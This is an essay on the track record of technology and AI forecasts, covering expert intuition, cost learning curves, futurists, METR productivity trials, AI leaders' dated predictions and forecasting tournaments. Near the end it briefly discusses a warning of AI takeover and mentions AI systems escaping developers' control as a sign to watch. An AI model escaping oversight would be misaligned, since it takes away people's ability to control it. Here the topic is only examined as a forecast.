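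Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers went through specific cases with the nurses and found a range of cues, some of them not yet in the medical literature.

People can feel just as sure without any such skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and was convinced he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. He and Klein conclude that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, and that it is safer to ask where the person learned it.

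Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he infected the patients. A famous investor could learn a similar false lesson if start-ups succeed partly because the investor's backing attracts customers and staff.

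Most professionals are skilled at only some parts of their work. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed commercially but unable to judge whether its shares are too cheap, because the price already reflects what other investors know. Kahneman and Klein think that individual share prices and long-term political events are close to impossible to predict.

### Do technologies give forecasters anything to learn from?

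Some aspects of technology are quite regular. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six proposed laws on the costs and production of 62 technologies. The best was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. If that percentage is *r*, the cost after *n* doublings is

cost = starting cost × (1 − *r*)ⁿ

The cost of batteries for electric trucks falls by about 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*. A battery that costs $100 will therefore cost about $72 after one doubling and $52 after two. Nagy and colleagues compared this kind of learning curve, known as Wright's law, with a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Moore's law predicted costs almost as well.

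Slow feedback is the bigger problem for long-range forecasts. An AI researcher who changes how a small model learns may find out within days whether the change helped, and can try hundreds of changes in a year. Someone who makes ten-year forecasts, waiting to see how each turns out before making the next, gets four results in a forty-year career. Chess masters, by comparison, need around 10,000 hours of practice. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, researchers should have good intuitions about their next experiment but much weaker ones about the next decade.

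Even where a pattern exists, people may use it less well than a formula does. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professional judgement with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Much of their advantage came from giving the same answer to the same case every time, which people often don't do.

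*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), by Jing Meng and colleagues, compared experts' forecasts of 2019 costs with forecasts from simple trend models, including Wright's law and Moore's law. It gave the models only data from before each forecast date, then checked both sets of forecasts against actual costs for six energy technologies.

The models did better overall. Their middle forecast was closer to the real cost for five of the six technologies, and the real cost fell inside their 90% range much more often than inside the experts'. But forecasts from both methods were too pessimistic for five of the six, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from CMCC, a climate research centre that took part. Six related technologies over at most ten years is a small test,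 and Meng and colleagues don't claim that models generally forecast better than experts. A trend model also needs past data, which a new technology doesn't have.

Forecasts for truck batteries were much further off. *Using learning curves* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts. The forecasts varied widely, but on the whole they predicted that prices would reach about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Battery packs reached that price in 2024.

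Experts may be more useful when asked about the technology than about its future price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which engineers rate how complex a design is and how much each customer needs it adapted, which they have good reason to know. Researchers then base the forecast on how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When they tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. However, the researchers already knew those costs, so it wasn't a real forecast.

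### Specialists, generalists and the certainty trough

In the best-known study of expert forecasting, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experienced political and economic experts for long-term predictions and compared them with what happened. In Kahneman and Klein's summary, the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They think the task was mostly to blame, because large historical events depend on too many accidents. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by about five years out.

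The experts' style of thinking made some difference to their accuracy. Tetlock borrowed the labels "hedgehog" for people who explain everything with one big idea and "fox" for people who combine many smaller ones, and the foxes forecast better. A specialist can be either. Some people who forecast AI rely mainly on one big idea, such as scaling laws or the hype cycle. They could still be right, but a fox would also want to know about chip supplies, customers and interest rates.

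Tetlock's questions were mostly about politics and the economy, where one election can change the answer. Predicting that computers will keep getting cheaper is easier than predicting a revolution, so his results probably understate how well experts can forecast technology.

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) argues that people who rely on a technology can be more confident in it than the people who work on it most closely. His main example is the accuracy of American nuclear missiles. The people who produced the accuracy figures were often unsure of them, because they knew how they had arrived at them. People who only relied on the figures were more confident. The strongest doubts came from people hostile to missiles, such as the 1964 presidential candidate Barry Goldwater, who wanted more bombers.

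MacKenzie's graph of uncertainty against distance from a technology shows the least uncertainty among people who rely on the technology but don't produce the knowledge about it. MacKenzie calls this low point the certainty trough, which is unrelated to Gartner's trough of disillusionment. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a discussion group's blog post, objects that the graph treats political motives as if they were distance, since Goldwater's doubts about missiles had more to do with wanting bombers than with his distance from the technology.

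If the same pattern holds in AI, the researchers who design a test will probably trust its scores less than the sales manager who presents them. But the pattern describes confidence, not accuracy, and doubtful engineers can be wrong too. Wireless telephony is one of several technologies whose success surprised even some of their inventors and promoters, according to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*.

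### Private information and its price

Insiders sometimes forecast better because they have information that outsiders lack. An employee who has seen an unreleased model's test results needs little intuition to predict that the next release will be better. This advantage disappears once the model comes out, and it helps little in predicting models that nobody has started building.

Data from inside a company can also reveal trends that outsiders take years to notice. The programmer Dan Luu writes that when he joined Google in 2013, it was obvious to insiders that most successful applications would have to be designed for phones first, yet some start-ups were still neglecting phones in 2016 and 2017. He adds that in 2012 quite a few people at Google independently wanted the company to bet heavily on deep learning, the neural network method behind today's AI.

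Good data doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Luu gives the example of Steve Ballmer, who said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. Ballmer ran Microsoft and had information as good as that of the executives who had foreseen the internet's importance a decade earlier.

Insiders also have money at stake. A chief executive who is raising funds would predict rapid progress whether or not the company was making any, so the prediction is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. An admission that the next product is late would be much more informative. Concern for reputation can instead make experts more cautious. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that fast. This may partly explain why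 the energy forecasts were so cautious.

A less obvious distortion comes from who joins a field in the first place. Suppose that 100 computer science graduates are choosing careers, and that 30 of them expect AI to transform the economy within 20 years. Of those 30, 15 go into AI, and so do 7 of the other 70. The field now has 22 recruits, of whom 15, or 68%, expect a transformation. Among all the graduates only 30% did, and nobody has learned anything yet. A survey that found insiders twice as optimistic as outsiders would be measuring this effect as well as any superior knowledge. (Professional critics of AI presumably select themselves too.)

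Insiders are also prone to what Kahneman calls the inside view, forecasting from the details of their own plan and ignoring how similar plans turned out. An engineer working on a driverless taxi might list ten remaining problems and give each a 90% chance of being solved within two years. If the problems are independent, the chance of solving all ten in time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The real chance is lower because the list leaves out problems nobody has noticed. Taking the outside view means starting from the base rate, such as how often earlier driverless taxi projects met their deadlines, and then adjusting for what is different this time. The engineer knows far more than an outsider about those differences but may never look up the base rate.

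### How well did earlier experts predict technology?

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the specific field made no difference. People were also worse at predicting a technology's effects than the technology itself, which counts against treating an engineer as an authority on jobs or share prices.

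In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought "very likely" by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade them. About 45% were judged accurate, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The four highest-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to the home and many uses for lasers. The four lowest-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends in underlying technologies, where falling costs allow more people to experiment.

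Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. If that means they gave each innovation a 90% chance, their average Brier score was

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser considers a kinder reading, in which "very likely" meant something like 65% to 90%. He finds it less plausible because Kahn and Wiener made a separate list of "less likely" innovations, and the odds they gave for those ran as high as 83%.

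It is harder to say whether 45% is a bad hit rate, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to assess the same list. A later review by Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder Muehlhauser worked for, found similar limitations in other retrospective studies, including Fye and colleagues (2013) and Kott and Perconti's (2018) study of military technology forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead. Many long-range forecasts are too vague to grade, and few come with probabilities. According to Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, two of the studies in that review reported overall accuracy of 76% and 37%. One group may have forecast better, or it may only have made easier predictions.

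### The dispute over futurists

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the same funder, wanted to know whether long-range forecasts of AI deserve any attention. He commissioned the research group Arb to grade predictions from the non-fiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. The predictions in the table were made at least 30 years ahead.

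| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous group | Hit rate if the whole group counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asimov** | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| **Clarke** | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| **Heinlein** | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky uses the first hit rate and calls the overall record "fine". He was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. Heinlein did badly, especially on the harder questions, where he got 1 right and 16 wrong.

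Luu thinks this is far too generous. He would exclude ambiguous cases but count near misses as misses, which would put the hit rates somewhere between the last two columns. He also thinks some of the "correct" predictions weren't predictions. One was a series of questions about whether computers might make sports less interesting.

He graded a different group himself, drawn from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The most accurate of those he could score was right 10% of the time. He counted 4 correct predictions out of 59, or 7%, for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers claim he is 86% accurate. He found that these futurists usually had a shallow understanding of the technology and seldom learned from their mistakes.

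Part of the argument is about how to combine grades from an earlier project, in which volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 from "true" to "false". Luu says Karnofsky's figure of 12% "true" comes from adding up all the individual grades, although volunteers had skipped whichever predictions they liked. If you average the grades for each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 round to "true". Luu is right that the total is hard to interpret, but averaging pulls grades towards the middle, so it also cuts the share that is flatly "false" from 52% to 30%. With either method, Kurzweil's misses greatly outnumber his hits.

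Luu's essay contrasts the futurists with people who have deep knowledge of computing. The programmer Steve Yegge, who worked at Amazon, made nine predictions in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years, and Luu scores him at about 50%. Luu rates Microsoft executives' memos from the 1990s even more highly for their vision. The executives foresaw, for instance, that the web browser would become a platform for software and threaten Windows.

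This is suggestive, but the comparison is biased in the insiders' favour. Luu says he picked them from memory after finding no accurate futurists on his list, and the Microsoft memos had no dates, so they couldn't be scored the same way. Yegge made only nine predictions, so his true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. He was also forecasting over a shorter period than most of the futurists. Luu replies that Yegge continued to be accurate after Luu first noticed him, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

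Hit rates are also a poor way to compare forecasters unless their predictions are equally hard. The economist Bryan Caplan has the best record in Luu's essay and won all 23 of the bets he reports. He did it largely by waiting for people to offer him rash bets and taking the safe side, and no one can use that method to predict what a new technology will do.

### Can programmers tell whether AI helps them?

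In 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested another kind of insider, people who use AI in work they know very well. It recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The programmers forecast how much time AI would save before they started, and estimated how much it had saved at the end. METR also asked economists and AI experts for forecasts.

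The table converts the results into the time needed for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| AI experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even 2% is far from the 20% time saving they believed in. Doing the work corrected only 4 minutes of their 43-minute error. All three groups wrongly expected AI to save time, but the programmers came closer than the economists or the AI experts, so knowing the work seems to have helped more than knowing the technology.

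Kahneman and Klein's second condition helps explain the mistake. These programmers had years of feedback about whether their code worked, but none about how long a task they did with AI would have taken without it, because they did each task only once.

The slowdown finding is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the original group 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new group 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because the programmers who expected the most from AI had become hard to study.

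Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns against the opposite mistake of quoting the 18% as a proven gain. METR calls its data "very weak evidence" for how much AI's effect has grown.

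The 2025 trial no longer supports the claim that AI slows experienced programmers down, but it still shows that skilled people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In the follow-up, programmers apparently had some idea of which tasks AI would help with, even if they couldn't say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks where programmers had predicted that AI would save substantial time, compared with 6% overall.

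Reports of large gains have since become common. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR suspects its staff had the earlier finding in mind, which would fit MacKenzie's observation that people who know how the evidence is made trust it less. Respondents also thought that AI had raised the value of their work by 30% in March 2025, when it was slowing down the programmers in the first trial. The respondents may have been right, since they were different people judging value instead of time, but they relied on the same kind of impression that had misled the programmers.

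Measuring output avoids relying on people's impressions. Epoch AI examined the code that contributors added to OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, and found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than an experienced programmer could have written in 24 hours without AI. Three AI models estimated the hours, so this measure has problems too. At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that AI coding agents had more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

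## How have the dated predictions of AI leaders and critics turned out?

People who put dates on their promises about AI have usually been too early. For the study of AI booms that Huxiu carried, Dongcha Beating's researchers collected 239 public promises and predictions that named a target year. Researchers, entrepreneurs and governments made them, the earliest in 1958. Thirteen came true on time, 5 came true late, 17 came true in part and 89 still haven't come true. The researchers put the share that came true on time at about 10%.

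Those four groups add up to only 124. Thirteen is 10% of 124 but 5% of 239, so the researchers must have excluded the other 115 from the calculation. They don't explain this when they report the rate, but most of the 115 probably have target years that are still in the future.

For the 89 unmet promises, the typical wait so far is 3.7 times as long as promised. The researchers suggest that when someone in AI promises something within three years, it may take ten or more. This rule is less reliable than it sounds because the ratio depends on how short the promises were. By 2026, a promise made in 2020 for "next year" had taken six times as long as promised, while a ten-year promise made in 2015 had barely missed its deadline.

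The sample is also skewed toward Elon Musk and self-driving cars. Musk made 78 of the 239 promises, mostly about self-driving cars, robotaxis and Tesla's humanoid robot, and kept 5 of them on time. Of the 95 promises about self-driving cars, 6 came true. But Musk alone doesn't explain the low rate. Everyone else kept 8 of their 46 to 119 graded promises on time, or 7% to 17%. The range depends on how many of the 124 graded promises were Musk's.

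Someone who knew nothing about AI and gave each of the 124 promises a 10% chance of coming true on time would have had an average Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.73 for someone who trusted the speakers and gave each promise a 90% chance.

Insiders do much better when they forecast the year ahead for the whole industry. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48% came true in full. Its authors grade their own predictions and can choose easy questions, but they have less reason to be optimistic than an executive whose product timetable also helps to raise money.

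### Chess, radiologists and robotaxis

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, wrote that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, after 39 years, or 3.9 times as long as they had allowed. (Dongcha Beating says the predictions it counts as late successes took between 1.8 and 3.7 times as long as promised, so it must either classify this one differently or contain a small error.) Simon and Newell were also wrong about the method, since they expected progress to come from imitating human rules of thumb, whereas Deep Blue relied heavily on searching enormous numbers of positions.

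Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. By 2021 AI could match specialists in tests on some kinds of scan. But radiologists also perform procedures, advise other doctors and handle cases unlike those the software was trained on. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. Hinton said that year that he had meant only reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His prediction was partly right if it covered only reading images, but his advice was still bad, because a medical student who followed it would have given up a secure and well-paid career.

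In April 2019, Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that he felt "very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year". Tesla didn't begin selling robotaxi rides until June 2025, and then only in one city with an employee in the passenger seat.

Carmakers with a more cautious reputation made the same mistake. Ford said in 2016 that it would have a self-driving car without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021. In 2022, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was developing their self-driving technology. General Motors said in 2017 that it would run driverless taxis in several cities in 2019, but it didn't start charging for rides until June 2022, and only in San Francisco.

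### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Dario Amodei made a much shorter-range prediction at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* quotes him as saying "I think we'll be there in three to six months" about a world where AI writes 90% of the code. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes nearly all of it.

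The first deadline was September 2025. If Amodei meant all code everywhere, he was clearly wrong. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction that autumn, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and only 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is rough evidence, but the figures are far below 90%. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* likewise found that companies were using more AI-generated code but the predicted industry-wide change hadn't happened.

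Amodei defended the prediction in an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, saying it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was "on many teams", though not uniformly.

A writer at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, thinks this was still wrong. The writer used Amodei's statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees to estimate that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic merged (added to a shared codebase) in autumn 2025. Counting every script that someone ran once and threw away would bring the share closer to 90%, but few people would have understood the prediction that way.

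In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, said he hadn't written any code for more than two months and that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company, according to Fortune (2026). Cherny was promoting his own product, and his figure was a rough estimate. If he was roughly right, Amodei's confident forecast came true at Anthropic one to five months late, and his tentative forecast, that AI might write essentially all of the code within a year, came true there on time.

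Redwood Research reads Amodei's "three to six months" as about a 65% chance of success within six months. That gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.42, which is poor but much better than the score for a forecast made with certainty. The Redwood author had expected the prediction to fail, and thinks Amodei deserves more criticism for claiming to have met the date than for missing it.

The prediction also mattered less than it seemed to. Redwood Research guesses that an engineer whose AI writes 90% of the code gets less than twice as much done, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Amodei complained that people thought his forecast had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers.

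Sam Altman made a vaguer prediction in January 2025, when he wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. Programming agents caught on. By September, Claude Code was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $500 million, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). But agents sold as personal assistants struggled to find users. Altman was right about programming but premature about most other work. Because he wrote "may" and didn't define "materially", he could have claimed success almost whatever happened.

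### Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like," a story that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year later. He has since left and founded the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI.

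*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the forecast's claims about 2022 to 2024. By its yearly figures, 19 were correct, 9 were ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 were wrong. (The printed totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) The share of correct claims fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as one would expect for predictions further ahead. One person graded the claims in about an hour, mostly by intuition, so another grader might well get different numbers.

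Kokotajlo's correct predictions include some that few people were making in 2021, such as that AI companies would earn enough revenue in 2023 to recover their training costs within about a year. One of his worst errors was in effect a hype-cycle forecast. He wrote that hype would begin to fade in 2024 because the expectations of the previous two years had not come true, and that growth in chatbot users would slow because companies had already reached most people who wanted one. Some corporate buyers lost faith around then, but the number of users kept climbing.

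Kokotajlo has since reviewed the story in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He correctly expected agents that could browse the web and use a computer in 2025, and AI assistants in 2026. He thought companies would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research problems. He expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political worlds, which mostly didn't happen, although he isn't sure how much influence bots have. He says he reasoned step by step about what people could do with the technology they already had, and that he was lucky to get some of the years exactly right.

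It is hard to rule out luck in one famous success, because many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and hardly anyone goes back to grade the stories that turned out badly. His second scenario, *AI 2027*, which he and his colleagues published in April 2025, is a fairer test because it was famous before anyone knew the outcome. In the story, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and becomes far more capable than people.

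In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It estimated a "pace of progress" for each measure, where 1 means that progress was as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

The scenario's individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that, on a test of how well AI uses a computer, one system came within three points of the scenario's August score in late September, and another beat that score a few days later. The article calls this remarkably accurate, though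 being a month late is less impressive for a forecast that was only five months old.

The overall figure of 0.65 also depends on the averaging method. It gives each category equal weight because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which the graders didn't want to count so heavily. The mean of the 15 individual predictions is 0.75, and the median is 0.84. The original scenario's graph of the length of programming task that AI could complete also contained an error. The actual length grew at 0.66 times the pace on that graph and 1.04 times the pace on the corrected version.

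The authors have since raised their estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9 of the scenario's pace. In a reply to an outside review on the blog Second Thoughts, they said that revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario and that company valuations, which they had graded at 0.44, were now about on trend. At 0.75 of the scenario's pace, events it sets two years after publication would arrive about eight months late. That would be much more accurate than most of the promises in the Dongcha Beating database, but the scenario's boldest claims are about 2027, and nobody can grade them yet. Progress also might not stay at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace.

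### How the sceptics have done

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast in January 2022 that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He chose the example himself, and OpenAI's chatbots were getting it right within about a year, so that prediction failed. His broader view, that text alone can't give a machine a human grasp of the physical world, could still be right, since a model can give the correct answer without the kind of understanding he had in mind.

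Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which was far more capable than its predecessors, and models have kept improving since. Marcus can answer that he was writing about reliability. In December 2022 he correctly predicted that GPT-4 would still make foolish errors and state falsehoods. The essay's title can't be graded because it doesn't specify which ability would stop improving, or when.

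He has also made a testable prediction. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten difficult tasks, such as writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by a sceptical programmer, includes the testable prediction that by July 2027 AI won't be able to make a video game of 2025 quality in a month. It also predicts that language models will still be "very stupid", which is probably too vague to test.

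The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, has tracked his predictions more carefully than most optimists or sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions, and he has graded them every January since. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the thing arrives before that year, so it remains correct even if the thing never arrives. AI promises have rarely come true on time, so a person with no special knowledge could build a good record by predicting delays.

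Even so, Brooks seems to have been too pessimistic about robotaxis. He predicted that before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area. Waymo was selling such rides in San Francisco by 2024. He could object that Waymo's cars sometimes get help from remote staff and so aren't fully driverless. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) makes the rate of human intervention the key measure in his new forecast for self-driving cars, which runs to 2036. He expects the success of self-driving cars in the United States to depend on Waymo and Amazon's Zoox.

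Brooks retired the tables of his 2018 predictions in the middle of 2026. He explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) that few dates remained and that many technologies had gone in directions nobody expected in 2018. He will keep reporting on three groups of technologies each January. His reasons are sensible, but other people will now have to grade any predictions left on the old list.

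### Which predictions went most wrong?

The table compares how long some of these predictions allowed with how long the event took.

| Prediction | Time allowed | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer becomes chess champion | 10 years | 39 years | 3.9 |
| Tesla runs robotaxis | 20 months | 74 months, with an employee in the car | 3.7 |
| General Motors runs driverless taxis in several cities | About 2 years | Over 4 years, in one city | About 2 |
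| AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code | 6 months | 7 to 11 months | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| *AI 2027*'s target for using a computer | 5 months | 6 months | 1.2 |
| *AI 2027*'s target for fixing software bugs | 3 months | Over 9 months | Over 3 |

Predictions about cars missed by years, while recent predictions about software missed by months. A car company has to build vehicles, satisfy regulators and prevent fatal accidents, whereas a software company can release a new model to everybody at once. But the ratios for the two groups overlap, and the software predictions in the table covered only a few months, except the one about chess, which missed by 29 years. Software may be easier to forecast than cars, or the misses may be smaller because the predictions covered less time.

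Collier suggested to Kokotajlo that people who expect fast progress in AI underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo used to believe this but now considers it a myth. He admits he was wrong about chip factories, but points out that he underestimated how many people would use chatbots, having predicted hundreds of millions for 2026. His point about chatbots is fair, but they spread through phones and computers that people already owned, so their growth is weak evidence of how quickly companies can build factories or put robots to work.

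Hinton's mistake had more to do with the gap between what a technology can do and what people do with it than with the gap between software and machines. Software that reads scans needs no new factory, yet it didn't replace radiologists. The 2025 evaluation of Kokotajlo's first scenario also found, on a quick look, that his technical claims held up better than his claims about society. The *AI 2027* results fit this pattern less well, since revenue grew faster than predicted while scores on the bug-fixing test lagged.

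Researchers' predictions weren't clearly more accurate than executives'. Simon, Newell and Hinton were among the most distinguished researchers in the field, and they were about as overconfident as the carmakers. Amodei trained as a scientist and runs a company, so he belongs to both groups. In these examples, executives mostly predicted when their own products would be ready, while researchers mostly predicted what machines would be able to do. A proper comparison would require asking both groups the same questions on the same day.

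### Why both sides think they were right

Journalists sometimes overstate predictions. Amodei said that AI "may" be writing all code in a year, but a caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) presents this as certain. Critics could then refute the caption while Amodei's supporters quoted his original words.

People also choose which predictions to check. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisits a forecast by Amodei that the writer had put in his calendar a year earlier because he expected it to be funny. It concludes that Amodei was wrong mainly in oversimplifying, but a critic who saves only the claims that sound foolish will end up with mostly foolish claims. Kokotajlo's admirers have the opposite problem, because they found him after his predictions had started to come true. The Dongcha Beating database collects promises, so it can't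 show how often sceptics wrongly said that something wouldn't happen.

Some of the most important predictions are still open, and a few will be hard to judge even after their deadlines. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic expects "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood worries that the company will be slow to admit it if this prediction turns out to be wrong. Redwood would like AI companies to make more forecasts for the next 3 to 12 months that outsiders can check, such as which programming tasks AI will be able to finish alone and how much it will speed up the company's engineers.

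In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. A takeover before November 2029 would show that the danger was real. If none happens, Christiano could still have been right, because "high" might mean 30%, and an event with a 30% chance usually doesn't happen. Grading the warning would require a probability, a definition of takeover agreed on in advance, and earlier signs to watch for, such as whether AI systems have escaped their developers' control and how hard they were to stop.

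## Did AI experts forecast recent progress better than outsiders?

Since 2022, experts have forecast AI progress somewhat better than outsiders have, but most experts still expected much less progress than there was. Several projects have shown this by asking both groups the same questions at the same time, before anyone knew the answers.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a contest in forecasting threats to humanity, such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They went through four stages of discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They made their last changes to their forecasts on 31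 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI outcomes that came true, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
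| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but they were still a long way off. On the Olympiad question, the Brier scores were

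Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

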